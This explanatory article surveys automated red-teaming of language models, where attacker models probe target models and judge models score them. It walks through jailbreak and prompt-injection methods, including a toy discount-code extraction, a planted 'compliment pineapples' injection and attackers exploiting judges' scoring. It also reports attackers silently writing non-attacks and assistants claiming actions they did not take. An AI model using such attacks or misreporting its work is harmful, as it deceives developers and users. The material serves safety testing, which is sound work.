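# Automated red-teaming with attacker, target and judge language models: design and dual-use risks

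## What is automated red-teaming?

Automated red-teaming means using AI models to look for failures in other AI models. Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its makers can fix the problems. Most automated red-teaming tests language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text and respond to the text users send them.

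An automated test has three roles. The attacker is a language model that writes inputs meant to make another model break its rules. The target is the model under test, or a product built on it, such as an email assistant. The judge is another model, or a simpler program, that reads the target's response and decides whether it counts as a failure. Since nobody has to write the inputs or read every response, a developer can repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times.

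### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colors during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems to find their weak points, and the practice then spread through the security industry. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended it for AI as well, and Microsoft set up a dedicated AI red team the same year.

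A security red team usually tries to break into something, such as a network or a locked building. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that, for chatbots and image generators, "red-teaming" increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, which may not involve a break-in. Official definitions are broad enough to include both. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behavior.

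### What counts as a failure

In ordinary software, a security flaw tends to be an isolated mistake that a small change to the code can often fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that language models' failures, by contrast, are hard to predict and explain, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. A developer can train a model to fail less often, or put filters around it, without finding the cause of the failures.

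Whether a reply is a failure depends on what the product is for and who is using it. For a chatbot open to the public, the failure that matters may be confident but false legal advice, while for a company's email assistant it may be disclosing private data to an outsider. Testers have to settle this beforehand in a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might misuse it or be harmed by it, and the harm that could follow. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars should give its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about people talking their way in should provide the personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may report that the vault is safe when it isn't.

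Some failures occur without an adversary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team plays the part of ordinary users as well as hostile ones. If a system produces the same harmful content for both, the team considers the ordinary user's case probably worse. Other failures are visible only across many responses. One picture of a female secretary doesn't show that an image generator is biased, for example, but fifty might. To check for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the results by hand.

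### System prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Many rules that a target can break are in its system prompt, the plain-language instructions that the developer places before everything the user types. For example, the developer of a bookshop's reading assistant might use the system prompt to tell the model to recommend novels and never give away an ending. Other rules come from the model's training, which may have taught it to refuse certain requests whatever the system prompt contains.

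A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer jailbreaks the reading assistant by wording a request so that it reveals who committed the murder. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that tries to redirect the model. For example, a prankster might plant a line in a page of book reviews telling any AI that reads it to finish with a compliment about pineapples. The injection works if a customer asks the assistant to summarize the page and the summary ends with that compliment. In a jailbreak the user is working against the developer's rules, while the user in the pineapple example has done nothing wrong and receives an altered summary.

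People constantly confuse the two, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Official vocabulary doesn't help much, because NIST calls both "prompt injection". The injection is direct when the user types the overriding instruction and indirect when the instruction arrives in outside material.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. NIST likens this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is falsely reassuring. Its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defenses as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two." Developers who share that view will design products assuming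 that some injections will succeed.

Whether a weakness can be fixed also depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or retrain the model when testers find a weakness. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. They can examine the model from the inside, and can also train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, so, as Sinha and colleagues note, nobody can repair a vulnerability in them after release.

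### One language model questions another

Automated red-teaming got its usual form from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published in February 2022 by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper cites as a warning Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Hostile users provoked Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Developers had since paid people to write test questions by hand, which Perez and colleagues judged effective but expensive. The expense limited the number and variety of failures the testers found.

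In their alternative, one language model (the attacker) generated questions, a chatbot (the target) replied, and a classifier (the judge, a program that sorts text into categories) scored each reply for offensiveness. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. For the judge, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher on an existing collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. The procedure ran without human testers, but the classifier's standard for offensiveness came from this earlier human work.

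The simplest version produced half a million conversation-opening questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the attacker. The most successful method was reinforcement learning, which here meant training the attacker by rewarding it when its questions drew offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible," because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. An attacker that repeats itself finds few kinds of failure even when its success rate is high, so designers of these systems have since had to trade success against variety.

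One of the reinforcement-learning attackers produced questions about as difficult and varied as those in the human-written collection. The human and automated questions also exposed different failures. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method, so the automated method mostly caught the chatbot replying offensively to innocent small talk. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human collection. Some of that gap must be due to volume, since half a million questions will include oddities that a hand-written set misses.

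Besides offensive replies, Perez and colleagues looked for leaked training data and contact details. A text comparison found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, and 821 of these repeated a passage that appeared there only once. In another test, 100,000 questions about phone numbers produced 3,206 replies containing a phone number. Many of the numbers were invented, but 479 distinct ones came from the training data, including around 200 helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave out in the wrong context. A similar test for home addresses produced only one address, which was apparently made up. Perez and colleagues concluded that the risk of leaking home addresses was low, though the result only covers the kinds of questions the attacker asked.

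Some findings made it clear how to fix the problem. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in the training text, and a developer could delete those copies.

The figure of 18,444 counts what the classifier flagged, and Perez and colleagues warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. A person can remove false alarms afterwards, but if the classifier misses a whole kind of failure, nobody will notice. The attacker is also biased and produces far more questions about some subjects than others. Perez and colleagues therefore offered the method as a complement to human testers.

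### Why automation spread, and what people still do

Human testing continued alongside automated testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. Human testers therefore have to work longer to find each failure in the larger models trained on human feedback.

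By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, most of them applications and features built around a model. The models had also learned to handle images and sound and to use other software, and each new ability gave attackers something to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the growth in both products and risks made fully manual testing impractical, so the team turned to PyRIT, a toolkit it had built to automate the routine parts. Automation also let the team repeat a test many times, which is useful because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again.

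OpenAI also relied on people for its early testing, including the outside experts who examined its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. By July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an attacker model of that name, the company was calling human red-teaming critical but, on its own, "difficult to scale." One reason was the time it takes. Developers now also want successful attacks as training material, so that the next model learns to resist them, and people cannot write enough of them. Both companies have invested in automation and so have a stake in this argument, but outside reviewers Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) describe the same bottleneck in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*. They add that human testers are inconsistent and overlook some routes of attack.

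People still have to decide which harms matter for a given product and recognize harms that have no name yet. For example, outside testers found that the voice mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a risk that nobody had listed. Outside experts also bring independence, which more in-house computing can't provide.

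Red-teaming also involves judging the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model could reliably spot hate speech but was less reliable in specialized fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they called in experts. This finding applies to the models of 2024 and may not hold for long. The team also kept people involved because ideas of harm differ between languages and cultures, and because a person is needed to judge how a chatbot's answer would feel to someone who has just lost a relative. But testers read a great deal of disturbing material, which is a reason to hand some of the work to machines.

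Majumdar and colleagues think the whole field has become too narrow, because a red team should question a project from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all. An attacker model can't do this by sending questions to a finished chatbot.

### Two questions

When one model writes the tests and another marks them, a low failure rate may mean that the target is safe, that the attacker tried too few kinds of attack, or that the judge missed failures. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests on a target directly. More than half of those 18 used AI models as judges. None had built-in support for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

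A program that finds ways past a model's safeguards is dual-use because a developer can use what it finds to repair the model, while someone else can use it to cause harm. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could speed up misuse. Companies differ on whether to make such tools public. Microsoft published PyRIT so that other organizations could test their own systems, whereas OpenAI keeps its strongest attacker model in-house.

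## How do the attacker, target and judge work together?

In the simplest version of DeepMind's 2022 method, the attacker wrote all its questions without seeing any of the replies. Many later systems run as a loop instead. The tester sets a goal, the attacker writes a message, the target replies and the judge scores the reply. If the score is high enough, the attempt counts as a success and the loop stops. Otherwise the attacker tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

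An ordinary program passes text between the attacker, target and judge and keeps a log. Whoever writes that program decides how much information each model receives, and those decisions affect which failures a test can find.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy shop runs an online assistant. Its system prompt contains the staff discount code, "marmalade," and an instruction never to reveal it. The goal of the test is to make the assistant reveal the code.

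The attacker receives the goal, but not the code word, and writes messages as a customer would. The target receives its system prompt and the customer's messages, with no sign that this is a test. The judge receives the goal, the code word, the latest reply and a rubric, which is a written scoring guide. It returns a short reason and a score:

- 1: the assistant refuses and gives nothing away
- 2: it declines, but confirms that a code word exists
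- 3: it gives a hint that isn't enough to identify the word
- 4: it gives away enough to make the word easy to guess
- 5: it states the word

The tester counts a 4 or a 5 as a failure and allows ten rounds.

In round 1 the attacker asks for the word outright. The assistant refuses, and the judge gives a 1. In round 2 the attacker asks a more general question about discounts. The assistant replies that staff have a code word it isn't allowed to share, and the judge gives a 2. In round 3 the attacker follows up on this, and the assistant gives a friendly reply that describes the word as something people eat at breakfast. The judge gives a 3. In round 4 the attacker asks about the hint and the assistant states the word. The judge gives a 5 and the loop stops.

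After each round, the program saves the attacker's message, the reply, the score and the judge's reason. The whole test counts as one successful attempt, but the log is more useful to the shop because it shows that the problem began in round 2, when the assistant confirmed that there was a secret. A judge that could only answer yes or no would have recorded three identical refusals and then a failure.

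### What the attacker learns from each round

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this loop called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The best-known automated method at the time searched for strings of characters that often looked like gibberish. It needed access to the target's parameters and about 256,000 queries for each goal. PAIR's attacker wrote ordinary sentences, didn't need access to the parameters and often succeeded in fewer than twenty queries.

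PAIR's attacker receives the goal and a record of its earlier messages, the replies and the scores. It writes a new message and a short assessment of how to improve on the last one. The target receives only the new message, without the earlier exchanges. The judge reads the message and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 otherwise. The loop stops at the first 1 or at the iteration limit.

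PAIR's attacker only ever receives a score of 0, because a score of 1 ends the loop. The 0 marks the attempt as a failure but doesn't show how close it came, so the attacker has to infer that from the wording of the target's reply. A score on the shop's five-point scale would be more informative, because a rise from 1 to 2 is a sign of progress.

The models that PAIR broke are now old. It succeeded on 88 of 100 test goals against Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and on about half against the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested. Against Llama 2 and two early Claude models, it succeeded on 0% to 4%. Success was most likely on the first or second query, and very long runs did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

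In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) kept the loop but hid the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. The attacker and target saw the whole conversation. Each judge saw only the goal, a five-point rubric and the latest reply, and none saw another judge's score. A conversation ended when the judges declared a jailbreak, when the attacker refused twice in a row to write a message, or after ten rounds.

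The log for each round contained the attacker's message, the reply, and every judge's score and reasoning. It also recorded the combined score, the largest gap between judges, and whether a judge was scoring a reply from its own model. Owiredu-Ashley released these logs but withheld the attack prompts.

Hiding the scores helps prevent the attacker from adapting to the judge instead of the target. Suppose the shop's judge mistakenly gives a 4 out of 5 to any reply that mentions breakfast. An attacker that sees its scores could steer every conversation toward breakfast and report a series of successes without learning the code word. Hiding the scores is also more realistic, since a person attacking a real shop would see the replies but not the scores. A developer who mainly wants to find failures quickly might still show the attacker its scores and check the successes by hand.

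Hiding scores during a conversation doesn't help if training has already rewarded the attacker for high scores. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way on tests of whether a model refuses disallowed requests, using rubrics that measured how close a reply came to the most harmful possible answer. To stop the attacker from exploiting the scoring, OpenAI rejected any attempt that already contained the disallowed content and only asked for it in another form, such as a translation. In the shop example, a customer could type "marmalade" and ask the assistant to repeat it, which would produce a reply containing the code word without teaching the customer anything. OpenAI also rejected attempts that didn't resemble a plausible user's conversation.

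Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, removed the feedback. Information in their framework flows one way, from an attacker to a target to a jury of several judges. The attacker doesn't receive the target's answer, so it can't adjust. In one of their examples, the attacker receives a passage about the Normans and writes a question that wrongly assumes they came from southern France. The target receives the passage and the question, and three judges vote on whether its answer is faithful to the passage.

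Alotaibi and colleagues argue that feedback could inflate the success rate. But leaving it out means missing failures that take several steps. Without feedback, the shop's test would have ended after round 1 with a score of 1.

They also argue that separating the roles prevents a model from marking its own work. They offer this as a reason for the design but have not tested it, and they did not compare the design with a single well-instructed model. The separation was also incomplete. Llama-3.1-70B served as attacker, target and judge, so some of its answers went to a jury that included it.

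| Design | Attacker sees | Target sees | Judge sees | Loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | Goal, earlier messages, replies and scores | The latest message only | The latest message and reply | At the first jailbreak, or at the query limit |
| ADVERSA (Owiredu-Ashley) | Goal, earlier messages and replies | The whole conversation | Goal, rubric and latest reply | At a jailbreak, two refusals in a row by the attacker, or ten rounds |
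| Three-role framework (Alotaibi and colleagues) | The source passage | The passage and one question | The passage and the answer | After one answer |

### One message or a conversation

When PAIR succeeds, it produces a single message that worked without any earlier conversation, so a developer can easily repeat the test after changing the model. Conversations are harder to replay because if the changed model answers differently in round 2, the attacker's old message for round 3 may no longer make sense.

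Testing with single messages can miss large differences between models. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) took 466 medical questions that a patient might ask and followed each with three more messages pressing for an unsafe answer. On the first message, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 34.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth message, with the same attacker, the rate had risen to 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1% for Claude. Claude's replies increasingly pointed out that the user was trying to manipulate it.

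Sheoran and Hao also compared a live attacker with a script. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a fixed set of follow-up messages produced unsafe answers 58.6% of the time by the fourth message. Having a model reword the script in response to each answer barely raised the rate, to 59.7%. An attacker that was free to choose its approach as well as its words reached 78.8%. A script makes targets easier to compare because they all face the same messages, but it probably misses failures that a live attacker would find.

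More rounds don't always help the attacker. ADVERSA's attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the other conversations, the targets settled into refusing. Each combination of goal and target had only one conversation, so this is weak evidence about any of the three models.

A judge that sees only part of the conversation may also miss a leak spread over several rounds. In both ADVERSA and MultiTurnPSB, the judge saw only the latest exchange or reply. If the shop assistant gave away one letter of "marmalade" per round, such a judge might score every reply as a minor hint, although the customer would end up with the whole word.

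### Where goals come from

Goals can come from a fixed list of examples or from a written policy, a distinction set out in *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). With a fixed list, each goal describes one unwanted behavior, and the judge decides whether the reply shows it. PAIR used such a list, with ten goals in each of ten categories. With a policy, the attacker may try to elicit anything the policy forbids, and the judge decides whether the reply breaks the policy. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, comes with such a policy, which defines 14 categories of unsafe content.

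For the shop, "reveal the discount code word" is a fixed example. A policy might instead forbid the assistant from disclosing information meant for staff. This would also cover supplier prices and the times when the shop is empty, without anyone having to list them.

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, prefer policies to lists of examples. No list can include every risk, and someone has to write new examples whenever the rules change. Developers can also train a model to refuse the exact items on a well-known list, which improves its score but may not make it safer on anything else.

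Fixed lists still have advantages over a policy. Everyone who uses the same list tests the same behaviors, and the judge has a narrower question to answer, with less left to interpretation. A policy also lets an attacker keep to one easy topic, as DeepMind's attacker did with invisibility, so Hu and colleagues measure the range of the attacks as well as the success rate.

### What the judge is asked

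*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges and found that they differ in how much guidance they get. HarmBench, a public benchmark, uses a classifier that receives a description of a harmful behavior and a reply, and decides whether the reply is an example of that behavior. JailbreakBench gives a general-purpose model a fixed rubric and asks for one overall verdict.

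Other judges break the decision into parts. StrongReject gives refusals a score of zero. It rates all other replies for how convincing and specific they are and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, so a vague or useless answer scores lower than a detailed one. JADES identifies the information that would fulfill the harmful request, scores the reply on each part and weights the results.

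*GuidedBench* (2025) goes further and supplies a checklist for each goal. The judge checks whether each item is present in the reply instead of deciding how harmful the reply is, and the score is the share of items it finds. The shop's checklist might cover whether the reply confirms that a code word exists, describes it, or states it. Checking for these takes less judgment than deciding whether the assistant "behaved badly," so a weaker model could probably do it.

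In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the judge's rubric from the tester's plain-language description of a goal. The team at NVIDIA wanted to test for problems that ordinary safety classifiers don't recognize, such as flaws in computer code. However, a mistake in the generated rubric affects every attempt at that goal.

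Scoring a reply is also separate from deciding what counts as a failure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) puts the scoring rubric in one document and the rule for converting scores into violations in another, so its makers can revise either alone. If the toy shop decides that even confirming that a code word exists is unacceptable, it can lower the threshold from 4 to 2 and reuse the old scores. The assistant's first failure then moves from round 4 to round 2.

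When the target can take actions, reading its replies isn't enough, because an assistant that says it has emailed someone the code word may have sent nothing or sent a word it made up. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses programs that check what happened in the application under test. In one of its online shopping scenarios, the goal is to make a buyer's assistant email private account details to a seller. The program searches the outgoing emails for real customer data and ignores the assistant's claims.

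### How a jury reaches a verdict

Some systems use several judges so that one judge's mistake doesn't decide the result. ADVERSA takes the median of three judges' scores and declares a jailbreak if the median is at least 4, which means that at least two judges gave 4 or more.

The judges in ADVERSA agreed unanimously on all four jailbreaks. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. For example, one judge scored a GPT-5.2 refusal as a 2 because it saw the response as acknowledging the request's context, while the others scored it as a 1. Owiredu-Ashley considers both readings defensible. Such disagreements don't affect the number of jailbreaks, but they would matter to a team that set its threshold at 2.

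The voting rule can greatly change the result. In one of Alotaibi and colleagues' experiments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a majority vote of the three judges classed 5.52% of answers as unfaithful, while a unanimous vote classed only 1.93% that way. Requiring unanimity produces fewer false alarms but misses more real failures.

Alotaibi and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

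κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often pairs of judges agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance is important when failures are rare. If each judge called 95% of replies safe at random, pairs would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

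Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on a labeling task and found that they were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding similar judges therefore does little to correct the errors they share.

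### Where the loop breaks

The attacker may refuse to attack. Many attackers are general-purpose models trained to decline harmful requests, and they may still decline when instructed to help with safety testing. In one of Sheoran and Hao's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the attacker and the target. The attacker refused to write the second message in 7.9% of conversations, the third in 32.2% and the fourth in 53.9%.

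The program running that experiment did not check whether the attacker had refused. It sent refusals to the target as if a patient had written them, and the judge scored the target's replies. Sheoran and Hao consider the results for the third and fourth messages contaminated and rely only on those for the second, although 37 of the 466 second messages were also refusals.

When the attacker refused to write an attack, ADVERSA's program recorded the refusal and sent nothing to the target. This happened in 3 of 115 rounds, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced slightly fewer attacks than its ten-round conversations suggest. But in preliminary runs, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If a tester counts such refusals as attacks that the target resisted, the target looks safer than it is.

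*ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models it tested refused to act as the attacker. Sometimes the model refused openly and ignored the required format, which stopped the program, so the refusal was easy to notice. At other times the model followed the format but wrote a message that made no real attempt at an attack. This produced a long, harmless conversation with low scores, which could easily be mistaken for a successful defense.

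Refusals also occur in self-play, where an attacker and its defenders improve by competing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used one set of parameters for both roles and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time as the attacker. The paper attributes the refusals to the model's earlier safety training carrying over into the attacker role.

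An attacker may also start well and then drift from its goal. In early ADVERSA runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker began to abandon its goal after about 15. It copied the target's helpful tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley's explanation is that the attacker was trained on single messages, so as the target's polite replies fill a long conversation, they pull the attacker toward the same style.

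Models can also confuse their roles when no one is attacking. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of models, most of them playing a customer and a seller. In one, a customer's agent that was supposed to negotiate for a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Depending on the model and the setting, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained role confusion, typically after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering still did it about a third of the time, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

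These were cooperative business conversations, so the percentages may not apply to red-teaming. But the team at Salesforce found the confusion only by looking for it, because the conversations they analyzed had ended in a completed deal and looked successful. An attacker in the toy shop could similarly drift into recommending board games, and someone reading a log of only the scores would see ten rounds of good behavior by the assistant.

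The attacker and judge sometimes work toward different goals. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the model preparing the attacker's instructions had changed the details of some goals. The attacker then tried to cause one failure while the judge checked for another, so the success rate was zero. A tester who didn't check the instructions could have concluded that the target was completely safe.

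The target can also fail in a way that nobody defined. The shop assistant might keep the code word secret in every round but, to be helpful, apply the staff discount itself. The judge would give it a 1 each time, because the rubric only mentions the word. Padmakumar and colleagues describe this weakness in detectors that search for fixed patterns, which reliably find what they look for but miss other ways of doing the same harm, and can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a failure. A broader policy against misuse of staff benefits would catch the discount, but its author would have to anticipate that kind of misuse too.

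Some attacks never reach the target. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated red-teaming services, including Microsoft's PyRIT, on 46 scenarios in 10 applications. Together the services caused confirmed violations in 18 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues warn against counting failed deliveries and timeouts as resistance, so the applications may not have been safe in the other 28 scenarios.

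## How are many attackers coordinated, and how is their coverage measured?

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. An early example was DeepMind's 2022 attacker, which kept asking about invisibility. Designers who want both success and variety have moved some decisions from the attacker to other components. A planner chooses what to test, a memory records how earlier attempts went, and a selector uses that record to choose the next attempt.

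### Success at the expense of variety

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker trained with a reward only for success broke the target in 96% of attempts but scored 0.02 for diversity. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 but succeeded in 1% of attempts. The diversity score compares the attacks' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a score near 0 means that the attacks were almost copies of one another.

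In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Existing remedies, which mostly encourage varied wording, didn't help. The researchers suspect this narrowness is why their defender struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with other models and measured how far apart the attacks on each goal were. In three training runs, first-attempt success rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, while the spread of the attacks fell by 37% to 39%. In two of the runs the spread grew at first, so an early check would have missed the problem. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings, but the spread still fell by 28% to 32% among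 attacks of similar length. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the fall look more certain than it is.

More successful attackers don't always produce less varied attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues found that, among their trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. However, an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied, on average, than those of the best of the trained attackers.

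Variety is important because a target is only as secure as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, put this in a formula. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacks of kind c. If C is the set of all kinds of attack and S is the set that a test includes, then:

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Leaving out some kinds of attack can make the target look stronger than it is, but never weaker. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

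### Separating the goals from the attacks

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI generated goals separately from attacks. A language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. In their prompt-injection tests, for example, one goal was to make an assistant urge the user to exercise daily, and the judge checked whether the reply did so. Goals are easy to vary because they don't have to work as attacks. The researchers then trained an attacker to achieve the goals, rewarding it for success and for differing from its own earlier attempts. One version measured differences in style separately from differences in subject, since the attacker could otherwise be rewarded for reusing the same trick on a new topic.

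In jailbreak tests against GPT-4 Turbo, this version succeeded 79% of the time with a diversity score of 0.14. For prompt injection, it succeeded 35% of the time and scored 0.20 for diversity, while an untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and scored 0.23.

The assigned goals influenced the jailbreaks less than expected from the design. The attacker's reward averaged two verdicts: whether the reply achieved the assigned goal, and whether OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged it. The attacker mostly learned to trigger the classifier. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that achieved the assigned goal, the success rate was 3% for the attackers trained to make repeated, varied attempts and 15% for a simpler version. The prompt-injection tests didn't have this problem because they didn't use a general classifier.

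GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but developers still face the same difficulty. Damianakis and Psounis note that GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained through self-play, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it faced only one defender. They also say Google rewards the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups successful attacks by meaning and counts the groups, so near-copies don't raise the score. Other researchers have left the attacker model unchanged and built variety into the program around it.

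### A planner and a memory

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can start from just the name of a risk category. If the toy shop's tester enters "disclosing staff information," the planner breaks this into parts, such as supplier prices, work schedules and the discount code, and generates situations in which each might come up. A second module turns these into test cases. For each case, the selector picks an approach from a library, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. A separate check determines whether the test still concerns staff information. If it has drifted to another topic, such as board games, the system replaces it.

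The memory has three parts. A long-term store keeps earlier test cases and the approaches chosen for them, so the selector can look up similar cases. A table tracks how often each approach has worked, how often the system has used it and how many queries it took. A short-term record lists what the system has tried on the current case.

Another agent updates the library by reading new research papers, writing code for promising approaches and testing them before adding them. People devised the library's first four approaches, and the agent added eight. On Llama-3.1-70B, the full library succeeded on 82% of goals, the agent's additions alone on 78% and the human approaches alone on 75%. The additions could replace the human approaches, but using both helped only a little.

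Zhou, Wu and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with four other systems on 240 goals from the HarmBench benchmark. On Llama-3.1-70B, its closest rival was AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up its own collection of strategies and succeeded on 67% of goals, while PAIR succeeded on 60%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28%, a fixed attack written by a person on 14%, and none of the four rivals on more than 5%. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer, with 76% against 69%.

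AutoRedTeamer used about 14 model calls per test case on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 26 for PAIR, which matches the 46% saving that Zhou, Wu and colleagues report. Preparing AutoRedTeamer's library took another 82 calls. AutoDAN-Turbo needed eight calls per test case but 60,000 beforehand, so it would use fewer calls overall only for a tester with a very large number of cases.

They also ran the planner on 314 risk categories from a published taxonomy. On Llama-3-8B, its test cases succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a human-written set covering the same categories. They report that the automated tests were about as varied as the human ones. The evidence is a plot of embeddings from three randomly chosen groups of categories, which is weak support for a claim about all 314.

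A system can also run several attackers at once. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes this arrangement in AI agents that test computer systems. An orchestrator program keeps the memory and assigns tasks to workers, which often run in separate computing environments with different abilities. Running workers in parallel saves time, but no worker can learn from a test that another hasn't finished.

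### Choosing what to try next

Suppose a tester has three families of tests. Family A has succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, family B in 2 of 4, and family C has failed in its only attempt. If a selector always picks the family with the highest success rate, it will keep using A, and the tester will never learn more about B and C. If it picks at random, two-thirds of its attempts on average will use B or C, however badly they do.

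Thompson sampling is a compromise between the two. For each family, the selector randomly draws one of the success rates that could have produced its record, with likelier rates drawn more often. It then tries the family with the highest draw. The draws for A always land near 60%, because 100 attempts leave little doubt about its success rate. The draws for B and C vary widely and are sometimes higher than A's.

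If the selector starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it picks A about 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. C's share will grow if it starts to succeed, but if it fails nine more times, the selector will almost never pick it again.

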